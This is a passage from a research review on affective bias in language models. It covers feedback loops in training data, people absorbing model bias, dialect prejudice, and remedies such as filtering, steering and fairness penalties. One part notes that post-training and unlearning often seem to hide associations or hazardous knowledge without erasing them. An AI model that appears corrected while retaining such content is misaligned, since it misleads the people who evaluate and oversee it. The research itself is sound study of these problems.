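| Classifier's | Human | 55.3% |
| People's | AI | 54.6% |

In a separate experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed participants pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which were of white men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man in 32.4% of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

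An accurate algorithm can also improve people's judgments. When people estimated the direction of moving dots alongside one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They were less aware of being influenced by a biased algorithm than by an accurate one, although both influenced them equally.

These experiments show that people can absorb a system's bias, but none of them tested a bias that links a social group with an emotion, or how long the change lasts. We can therefore only infer that chatbot users would absorb fear of Muslims, or the unequal empathy that Hou and colleagues found in models, in the same way.

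### A numerical model of the loop

People post text from language models online, and developers collect online text to train later models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed what happens when this repeats. Their setup starts with data from people. In each round, people add $m$ new examples, the newest model generates $k$ more, and developers train the next model on everything collected so far.

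Applied to emotions, let $b_t$ be the share of emotional sentences about a group that express fear after round $t$, and let $n_{t-1}$ be the number of sentences before that round. If $f(b)$ is the fearful share in the output of a model trained on text with share $b$, then

$$b_t=\frac{n_{t-1}\,b_{t-1}+m\,b_0+k\,f(b_{t-1})}{n_{t-1}+m+k}$$

Suppose there are 100 sentences to begin with, 60 of them fearful. Each round adds 20 sentences by people, still 60% fearful, and 80 by the newest model. The result depends on how the model's output compares with its training text:

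| Fearful share of the training text | Output matches the text | Output is 5 points more fearful | Output always expresses the likelier emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Round 1 | 60% | 62% | 76% |
| Round 2 | 60% | 63% | 81% |
| Round 3 | 60% | 64% | 84% |
| Round 10 | 60% | 67% | 89% |
| Eventual limit | 60% | 80% | 92% |

If a model's output has the same emotional bias as its training text, adding that output to the text leaves the bias unchanged. But a model that always picks the likelier emotion soon fills the training text with fearful sentences when that emotion is fear.

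Between these extremes, the bias grows but has a ceiling. If each model's output differs from its training text by at most $\delta$, Taori and Hashimoto prove that

$$\left|f(b_t)-b_0\right|\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With the numbers above and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is $5\times0.05$, or 25 percentage points, so the fearful share of the output can't exceed 85%. If people wrote half of the new sentences, the maximum would be 70%. If they wrote none, the share could rise to 100%.

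### When the loop is stable

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments broadly fit this account. In image categories where about 70% of the people were women, their first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new images, the figure reached 97%. In categories where most people were men, the bias grew in the opposite direction. A different classifier, which reproduced its training data closely, hardly changed, with its overuse of the label "dog" growing by only 0.8 percentage points.

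For text, they trained GPT-2 to complete sentences and measured toxicity. With a method close to random sampling, toxicity was still about 14.5% after 13 rounds, but with beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it fell by about three points to 11.5%. The first model had been less toxic than its training data (23%), and the loop amplified that difference. A loop can therefore reduce a bias if each model's output is less biased than the text it learned from.

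The formula assumes that people's own writing never changes. But Glickman and Sharot found that people drift towards a biased system. If people's writing moved a fraction $c$ of the way from its original bias towards the model's, the limit would become

$$\frac{m+k}{m(1-c)}\,\delta$$

With $c=0.25$, the ceiling in the example would rise from 85% to about 93%. New text written by people would still slow the growth of the bias, but not as much.

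Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the topics and prompts stay the same and that people don't select which outputs to post. Selection could matter a great deal, because users might discard hateful text or share the most shocking examples, as they did with Grok's output.

### Does bias compound across generations?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that models are already getting worse because biased outputs shape people's decisions, and the results of those decisions enter the text and feedback that train the next model. They cite hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased language model copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and people resisted only when a model's bias was extreme. They also cite studies in which newer models had stronger biases than older ones.

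The hiring experiments support the claim that bias passes from models to people. The comparison of model generations is much weaker evidence that the bias then returns to the training text, because newer models also differ in size, design, training text and post-training. Any of these differences could increase a bias without the models learning from earlier models' outputs.

Not every bias has grown. The share of stories about Muslims that were violent fell sharply between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, then partly rose again in ChatGPT. Changes in post-training explain that pattern more easily than steady compounding does. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also rely on findings that models exaggerate the biases in their training data, but comparing unlike things can produce much of that apparent amplification.

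### Observed and assumed links

Output can return to a model through web search, without retraining. When users asked a later version, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme about Grok's earlier posts, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison. The search results changed the model's context but not its parameters, so different results could reverse the effect.

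Training on earlier model output is also a practical concern. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers watermarked the company's online translations because they worried that its translation model would learn from its own output. Some developers now generate training text deliberately, as the BhashaKritika project did.

No study has followed an association between a group and an emotion all the way around the loop. The evidence for each link is uneven:

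| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A model learns bias from text | Observed for stereotypes and hostility, mostly in small models |
| Its output is more biased than the text | Observed for some image labels, but unsettled for emotions and groups |
| People absorb the bias | Observed for faces, occupations and hiring, but not for fear of a group |
| Those people write more biased text | Assumed |
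| Models' output enters training text | Observed, but the amount of emotional text about groups is unknown |
| The next model is more biased as a result | Observed in experiments with image labels, but assumed for emotions in language models |

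## What reduces affective bias, and what does each remedy leave in place?

Developers can try to weaken the link a model learns between a group and an emotion by changing the training text, adjusting the training process, or intervening when someone uses the finished model. Tests of these remedies mostly measure sentiment, toxicity or stereotypes. None of the tests below measured fear, anger or sadness separately, so applying their results to affective bias is partly an inference.

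### Rebalancing the text by regard

After classifying how web pages present different groups, Udagawa and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance. They deleted sentences with negative regard until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. They then recalculated the probability of particular words in sentences about each group:

| Group | Word | New probability as a share of the old one |
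|---|---|---|
| White | "supremacist" | 19% |
| White | "racists" | 18% |
| Arab | "terrorist" | 46% |
| Arab | "assaults" | 26% |
| Arab | "generosity", "hospitality" | up to 112% |

If 20% of the sentences about white people are negative, reducing that share to 1% means deleting about 96% of them, or 19% of all sentences that mention white people. Deleting negative sentences doesn't remove a word from sentences with neutral or positive regard, which may be why "terrorist" fell least. If between 5% and 20% of the sentences about Arabs were negative, about a third of those containing "terrorist" must have had a neutral or positive label.

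One sentence the researchers say the filter might delete reports that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone. The filter would therefore remove some text that a model could learn about racism from, along with text hostile to white people.

Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the rebalanced text, because of the cost. In the earlier experiment with partisan posts, removing half of the hostile sentences barely reduced a model's hostility, so halving the link between "Arab" and "terrorist" in the text might not halve it in a model.

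### Swapping group terms

Developers can add a copy of each sentence with the group changed, instead of deleting text. In the toy corpus used earlier, "afraid" mostly followed the Muslim man. Adding the swapped copies gives each man five sentences that end in "afraid" and five that end in "happy", so the man's religion no longer helps a model predict the last word.

Swapping gendered words reduced stereotypes in the very small models that Trhlik and colleagues trained from scratch. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study in which this method preserved a model's performance much better than editing its word vectors did.

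Religious terms are harder to swap than gendered ones. For example, "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes false if "Christians" replaces "Muslims". "Taliban" has no obvious Christian counterpart, so a list of swaps would probably leave it unchanged, along with any link between Islam and threat that a model learns from it. Swapping also treats all three emotional relations alike. It balances "People fear Muslims", but it also turns a true report that Muslims feared attacks after a mosque shooting into a false one about Christians.

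### Removing toxic text

Filters for toxic text are more common than either of these methods, but different filters flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. One word list mostly matched sexual terms, while the five most frequent matches for another included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to".

Quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that target harmful text. One that favoured pages resembling WebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the harmful share of the text rose by about a quarter.

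Toxicity filters can also remove text by and about minorities, as the C4 word list did with African American English. They can affect narrower groups too. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose names the filters removed, but it wasn't one of the top five before filtering.

A further objection is that a model may need some toxic text to learn what toxicity is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with one billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The amount of C4 text stayed the same. They then applied several corrections and had the models continue prompts from ToxiGen, a collection that includes hostile text about 13 groups. These are the average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100:

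| Correction | C4 only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering here means moving a model's activations away from a direction for toxicity. The toxic text made the uncorrected model worse but made every correction more effective, though only slightly for fine-tuning. Above 10% toxic text, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

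Li and colleagues explain this through what they call entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

When the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for another feature, such as informal speech, suppressing one also damages the other. In a toy model, a rare concept's overlap with other concepts fell as it became more common in the training text. The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Classifiers that detected toxicity from the activations were more accurate in the model trained on 25% toxic text, but only by about one percentage point on average.

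The result is a reason to test filters together with post-training, but not to stop filtering. Anyone running an open model can leave out the correction and get a more toxic model. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, though weak steering had little effect. Most importantly for affective bias, the scores are averages across groups, so they don't show whether the gaps between groups shrank.

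### Penalising different sentiment in matched pairs

Developers can leave the text as it is and change what training rewards. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for treating matched pairs differently. They first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a small classifier to read sentiment from its activations. After that, they continued training on text that mentioned particular groups, using the loss

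$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,d(x,\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the text up to and including a group word, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same text with a word for another group in its place. The distance $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the two texts. $\lambda$ determines how much fairness counts relative to prediction.

In one version, $d$ compared the activations directly, which pushes a model towards discarding all information about the group. In another, it compared only what the sentiment classifier extracted from them, which should leave other information about the group intact.

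To measure the result, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of each prompt and scored their sentiment $S$ from 0 to 1. The difference between two prompts is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

$$W_1=\text{mean}_{\tau}\left|P(S>\tau)-P(\tilde{S}>\tau)\right|$$

The distance between two words is the gap between the shares of their continuations that score above a threshold $\tau$, averaged over all $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Before any correction, the distance between "baker" and "accountant" in GPT-2 was 0.13, with more positive text about bakers.

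Both penalties reduced the differences between countries, between occupations, and between men's and women's names. In a small check with human ratings, the sentiment penalty reduced the distance between "designer" and "accountant" from 0.333 to 0.056, and between "Libya" and "Iceland" from 0.291 to 0.155.

The cost was relevance. These are results for occupations in the model trained on news:

| Penalty | Continuations relevant to the prompt | Continuations that mention the occupation | Perplexity |
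|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| On activations, $\lambda=1$ | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 |
| On activations, $\lambda=100$ | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |
| On sentiment, $\lambda=10$ | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| On sentiment, $\lambda=1000$ | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, barely changed even when the model had almost stopped writing about the occupation in the prompt. A developer who checked only perplexity would miss this loss of relevance. At a similar level of fairness, the sentiment penalty kept the text more relevant to the prompt than the penalty on activations did.

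The sentiment classifier learned from labels produced by Google's sentiment analyser, which journalists had found to be biased. A biased classifier could make a model match the wrong thing, so Huang and colleagues also evaluated the results with other tools, including a simple count of positive and negative words.

Texts with the same sentiment can also differ in the emotions they express. The method would work with a classifier for fear or anger instead, though the researchers did not test this.

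### Dialect and post-training

Post-training makes models less openly hostile, but it can leave covert bias, which appears when a name or dialect signals a group that the text never mentions. The violent stories and refusals that followed Muslim names are examples. The main evidence for dialect comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024).

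The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standardised American English, without mentioning race. In one version of the test, each of 2,019 tweets had a translation with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". In another, the tweets in the two dialects were unrelated, which is more realistic because people who speak different dialects often write about different topics.

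The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to different adjectives. They also asked the models about African Americans directly. GPT-4 most strongly associated African Americans with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but it most strongly associated speakers of African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

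The models' decisions also differed by dialect. They associated standardised English more with jobs such as professor and economist, and African American English more with jobs such as cook and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standardised English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standardised English.

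The figures show that dialect alone can change a decision, but they don't predict real sentencing, because no court would decide a case this way. Further tests suggested that a general dislike of dialects or nonstandard grammar couldn't fully explain the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and they may differ in more than human feedback. Larger models also had less open prejudice but more dialect prejudice than smaller ones.

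The researchers suggest that developers filter and correct the racism they recognise, and that few people recognise prejudice against a dialect. People who rate a model's answers can mark down an insult about Black people, but they may never see how the model judges the writer of an informal message. The adjectives describe traits, not emotions, but the problem probably extends to emotions, because emotion detectors also overestimate anger in African American English.

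GPT-4 is no longer a current model, but alignment training still "often generalizes poorly", according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training a model to speak fairly about Muslims may therefore do little to reduce bias in a story about someone called Ayman.

Post-training may also hide an association instead of removing it, as the stereotypes that survived in OLMo 2's activations suggest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge. A social association is spread across far more text than a set of technical facts, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier to erase.

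### Prompts

Users and companies that can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four kinds of prompt with four kinds of training. One of their questions describes an office shared by a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, then asks who is productive. The description doesn't contain the answer. Their Bias-Free Score is

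$$\frac{N_{\text{anti-stereotypical}}+N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{stereotypical}}+N_{\text{anti-stereotypical}}+N_{\text{unknown}}}$$

These are averages for the open models in the study, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Bias-Free Score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 55% |
| Prompt: warn about a type of bias | 64% |
| Prompt: check the first answer and revise it | 79% |
| Prompt: rewrite the question to avoid bias | 84% |
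| Prompt: think step by step to avoid bias | 85% |
| Training: imitate anti-stereotypical answers | 51% |
| Training: prefer anti-stereotypical answers | 58% |
| Training: subtract a "bias vector" from the parameters | 71% |
| Training: reward helpful and harmless answers | 44% |

The last figure covers only four of the six open models, whose average without correction was 58%. In five-turn conversations, the simple warning worked much better, raising the average from 72% to 92%, while rewriting the question raised it only to 77%. The best prompt therefore depends on the task, though step-by-step thinking did well on both.

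The score exaggerates the advantage of prompts. The question about the office asks the model to choose between only two answers, the jogger and the wheelchair user. A model that picked at random would score 50%, and one that always chose the wheelchair user would score 100%, although it would also be judging by identity. Many of the low scores may therefore reflect guessing more than a strong stereotype. The best prompts seem to work largely by making a model refuse to guess.

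That also makes the comparison with training somewhat unfair, because three of the training methods used examples that reverse a stereotype, such as a physicist who is a young woman. These examples teach a model to give a different answer rather than to say that the answer is unknown.

A prompt can change a model's answer without changing the association behind it. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to check for stereotypes, the measured gap in valence between groups often did not shrink. Prompts that create a positive mood have a similar limit. Including compliments about Muslims in the prompt made GPT-3's stories less violent, but apparently by changing the topic.

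### Steering activations

Steering acts on the model's internal representations while it generates an answer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, applied it only when a detector found signs of bias:

1. A linear classifier learns to distinguish activations that lead to a stereotyped answer from those that lead to a neutral one.
2. The researchers take 110 questions and pair each with a stereotyped answer and with "not enough information" or a similar reply. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the steering vector: $v=\frac{1}{110}\sum_i(a_i^{\text{neutral}}-a_i^{\text{stereotyped}})$.
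3. When the model answers a new question, the classifier checks its activations. If it detects bias, the program adds $v$ to them.

On the multiple-choice test BBQ, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 90.2% when a detector controlled the vector. With the vector always on, accuracy fell to 62.2%, so the detector is essential. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.4 percentage points in the six models tested.

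The BBQ results probably overstate how well the method works, because the detector and the vector were both built from BBQ questions. On UnQover, another set of questions with no correct choice between two people, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures preference for stereotypes, the six models' scores fell by only about one point on average, from around 70%. The method evidently changed the models' answers much more than it changed this preference.

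The vector may partly represent "decline to answer", since that is what separates the paired examples. A model that declines too often does badly on BBQ, which includes questions that the text does answer. A prompt-based method in the same study raised Llama 3's accuracy on UnQover to 99.8% but reduced its accuracy on BBQ to 55.5%. Steering improved both scores, so it did more than make the model decline every time.

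To reduce affective bias, researchers could replace the steering vector $v$ with one that reduces fear. The detector would then have to tell whether fear comes from a group's name or is justified by the events. Otherwise, steering could make a model describe a Muslim man as calm while someone attacks him.

### What should a remedy aim for?

These remedies have different goals. Udagawa and colleagues want negative regard to be equally low for every group, Huang and colleagues want sentiment to be equal across groups, and Xu and colleagues want a model to avoid stereotyped guesses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fair behavior is hard to specify, and suggest that laws or regulators might define it.

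It is easy to measure whether a model attributes emotions equally to all groups, but equal attributions can be inaccurate. Suppose that after an attack on a mosque, 40% of the Muslims in a town and 10% of the Christians say they are afraid. A model that attributes fear to 25% of each group is wrong about both by 15 percentage points. Its estimates also hide the attack's effect on the people it targeted.

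An accurate model would preserve that difference, but building one requires knowing what people feel. Training text is a poor guide to this because it records what people chose to write. Even a correct average can mislead about individuals. In this town, a model that assumed every Muslim was afraid would be wrong about 60% of them.

A model could also infer nothing from a person's identity and rely only on what the person says or does. This would often lose little accuracy, since Turdubaeva and Lee found that giving models a person's nationality generally didn't help them identify the person's emotions. But identity sometimes helps to explain an emotion. If someone firebombs a man's mosque, a model that ignored his religion would understand his fear less well.

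The right goal therefore depends on how the model is used and whether the emotion is directed at a group or attributed to a person. Equality is the best default for emotion toward a group, because nothing about Muslims in general justifies fear of a Muslim man on a bus. When a model attributes emotion to a person, it should rely on evidence about that person and use identity only where it bears on the events. In news and history, it should report real differences and say who felt what. In hiring and criminal cases, it should draw no conclusions from identity. The convictions in Hofmann and colleagues' study fail all of these standards, since a defendant's dialect is not evidence of guilt.

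Researchers could test a remedy with two sets of paired scenarios that differ only in whether the man described is Muslim or Christian. In the first set, religion would be irrelevant. For example, if the man misses his train, the model should attribute the same emotions to him in both versions. In the second set, religion would matter, so if he hears of an attack on a mosque, the answers should differ. A model that had only learned to ignore religion would pass the first set but fail the second.
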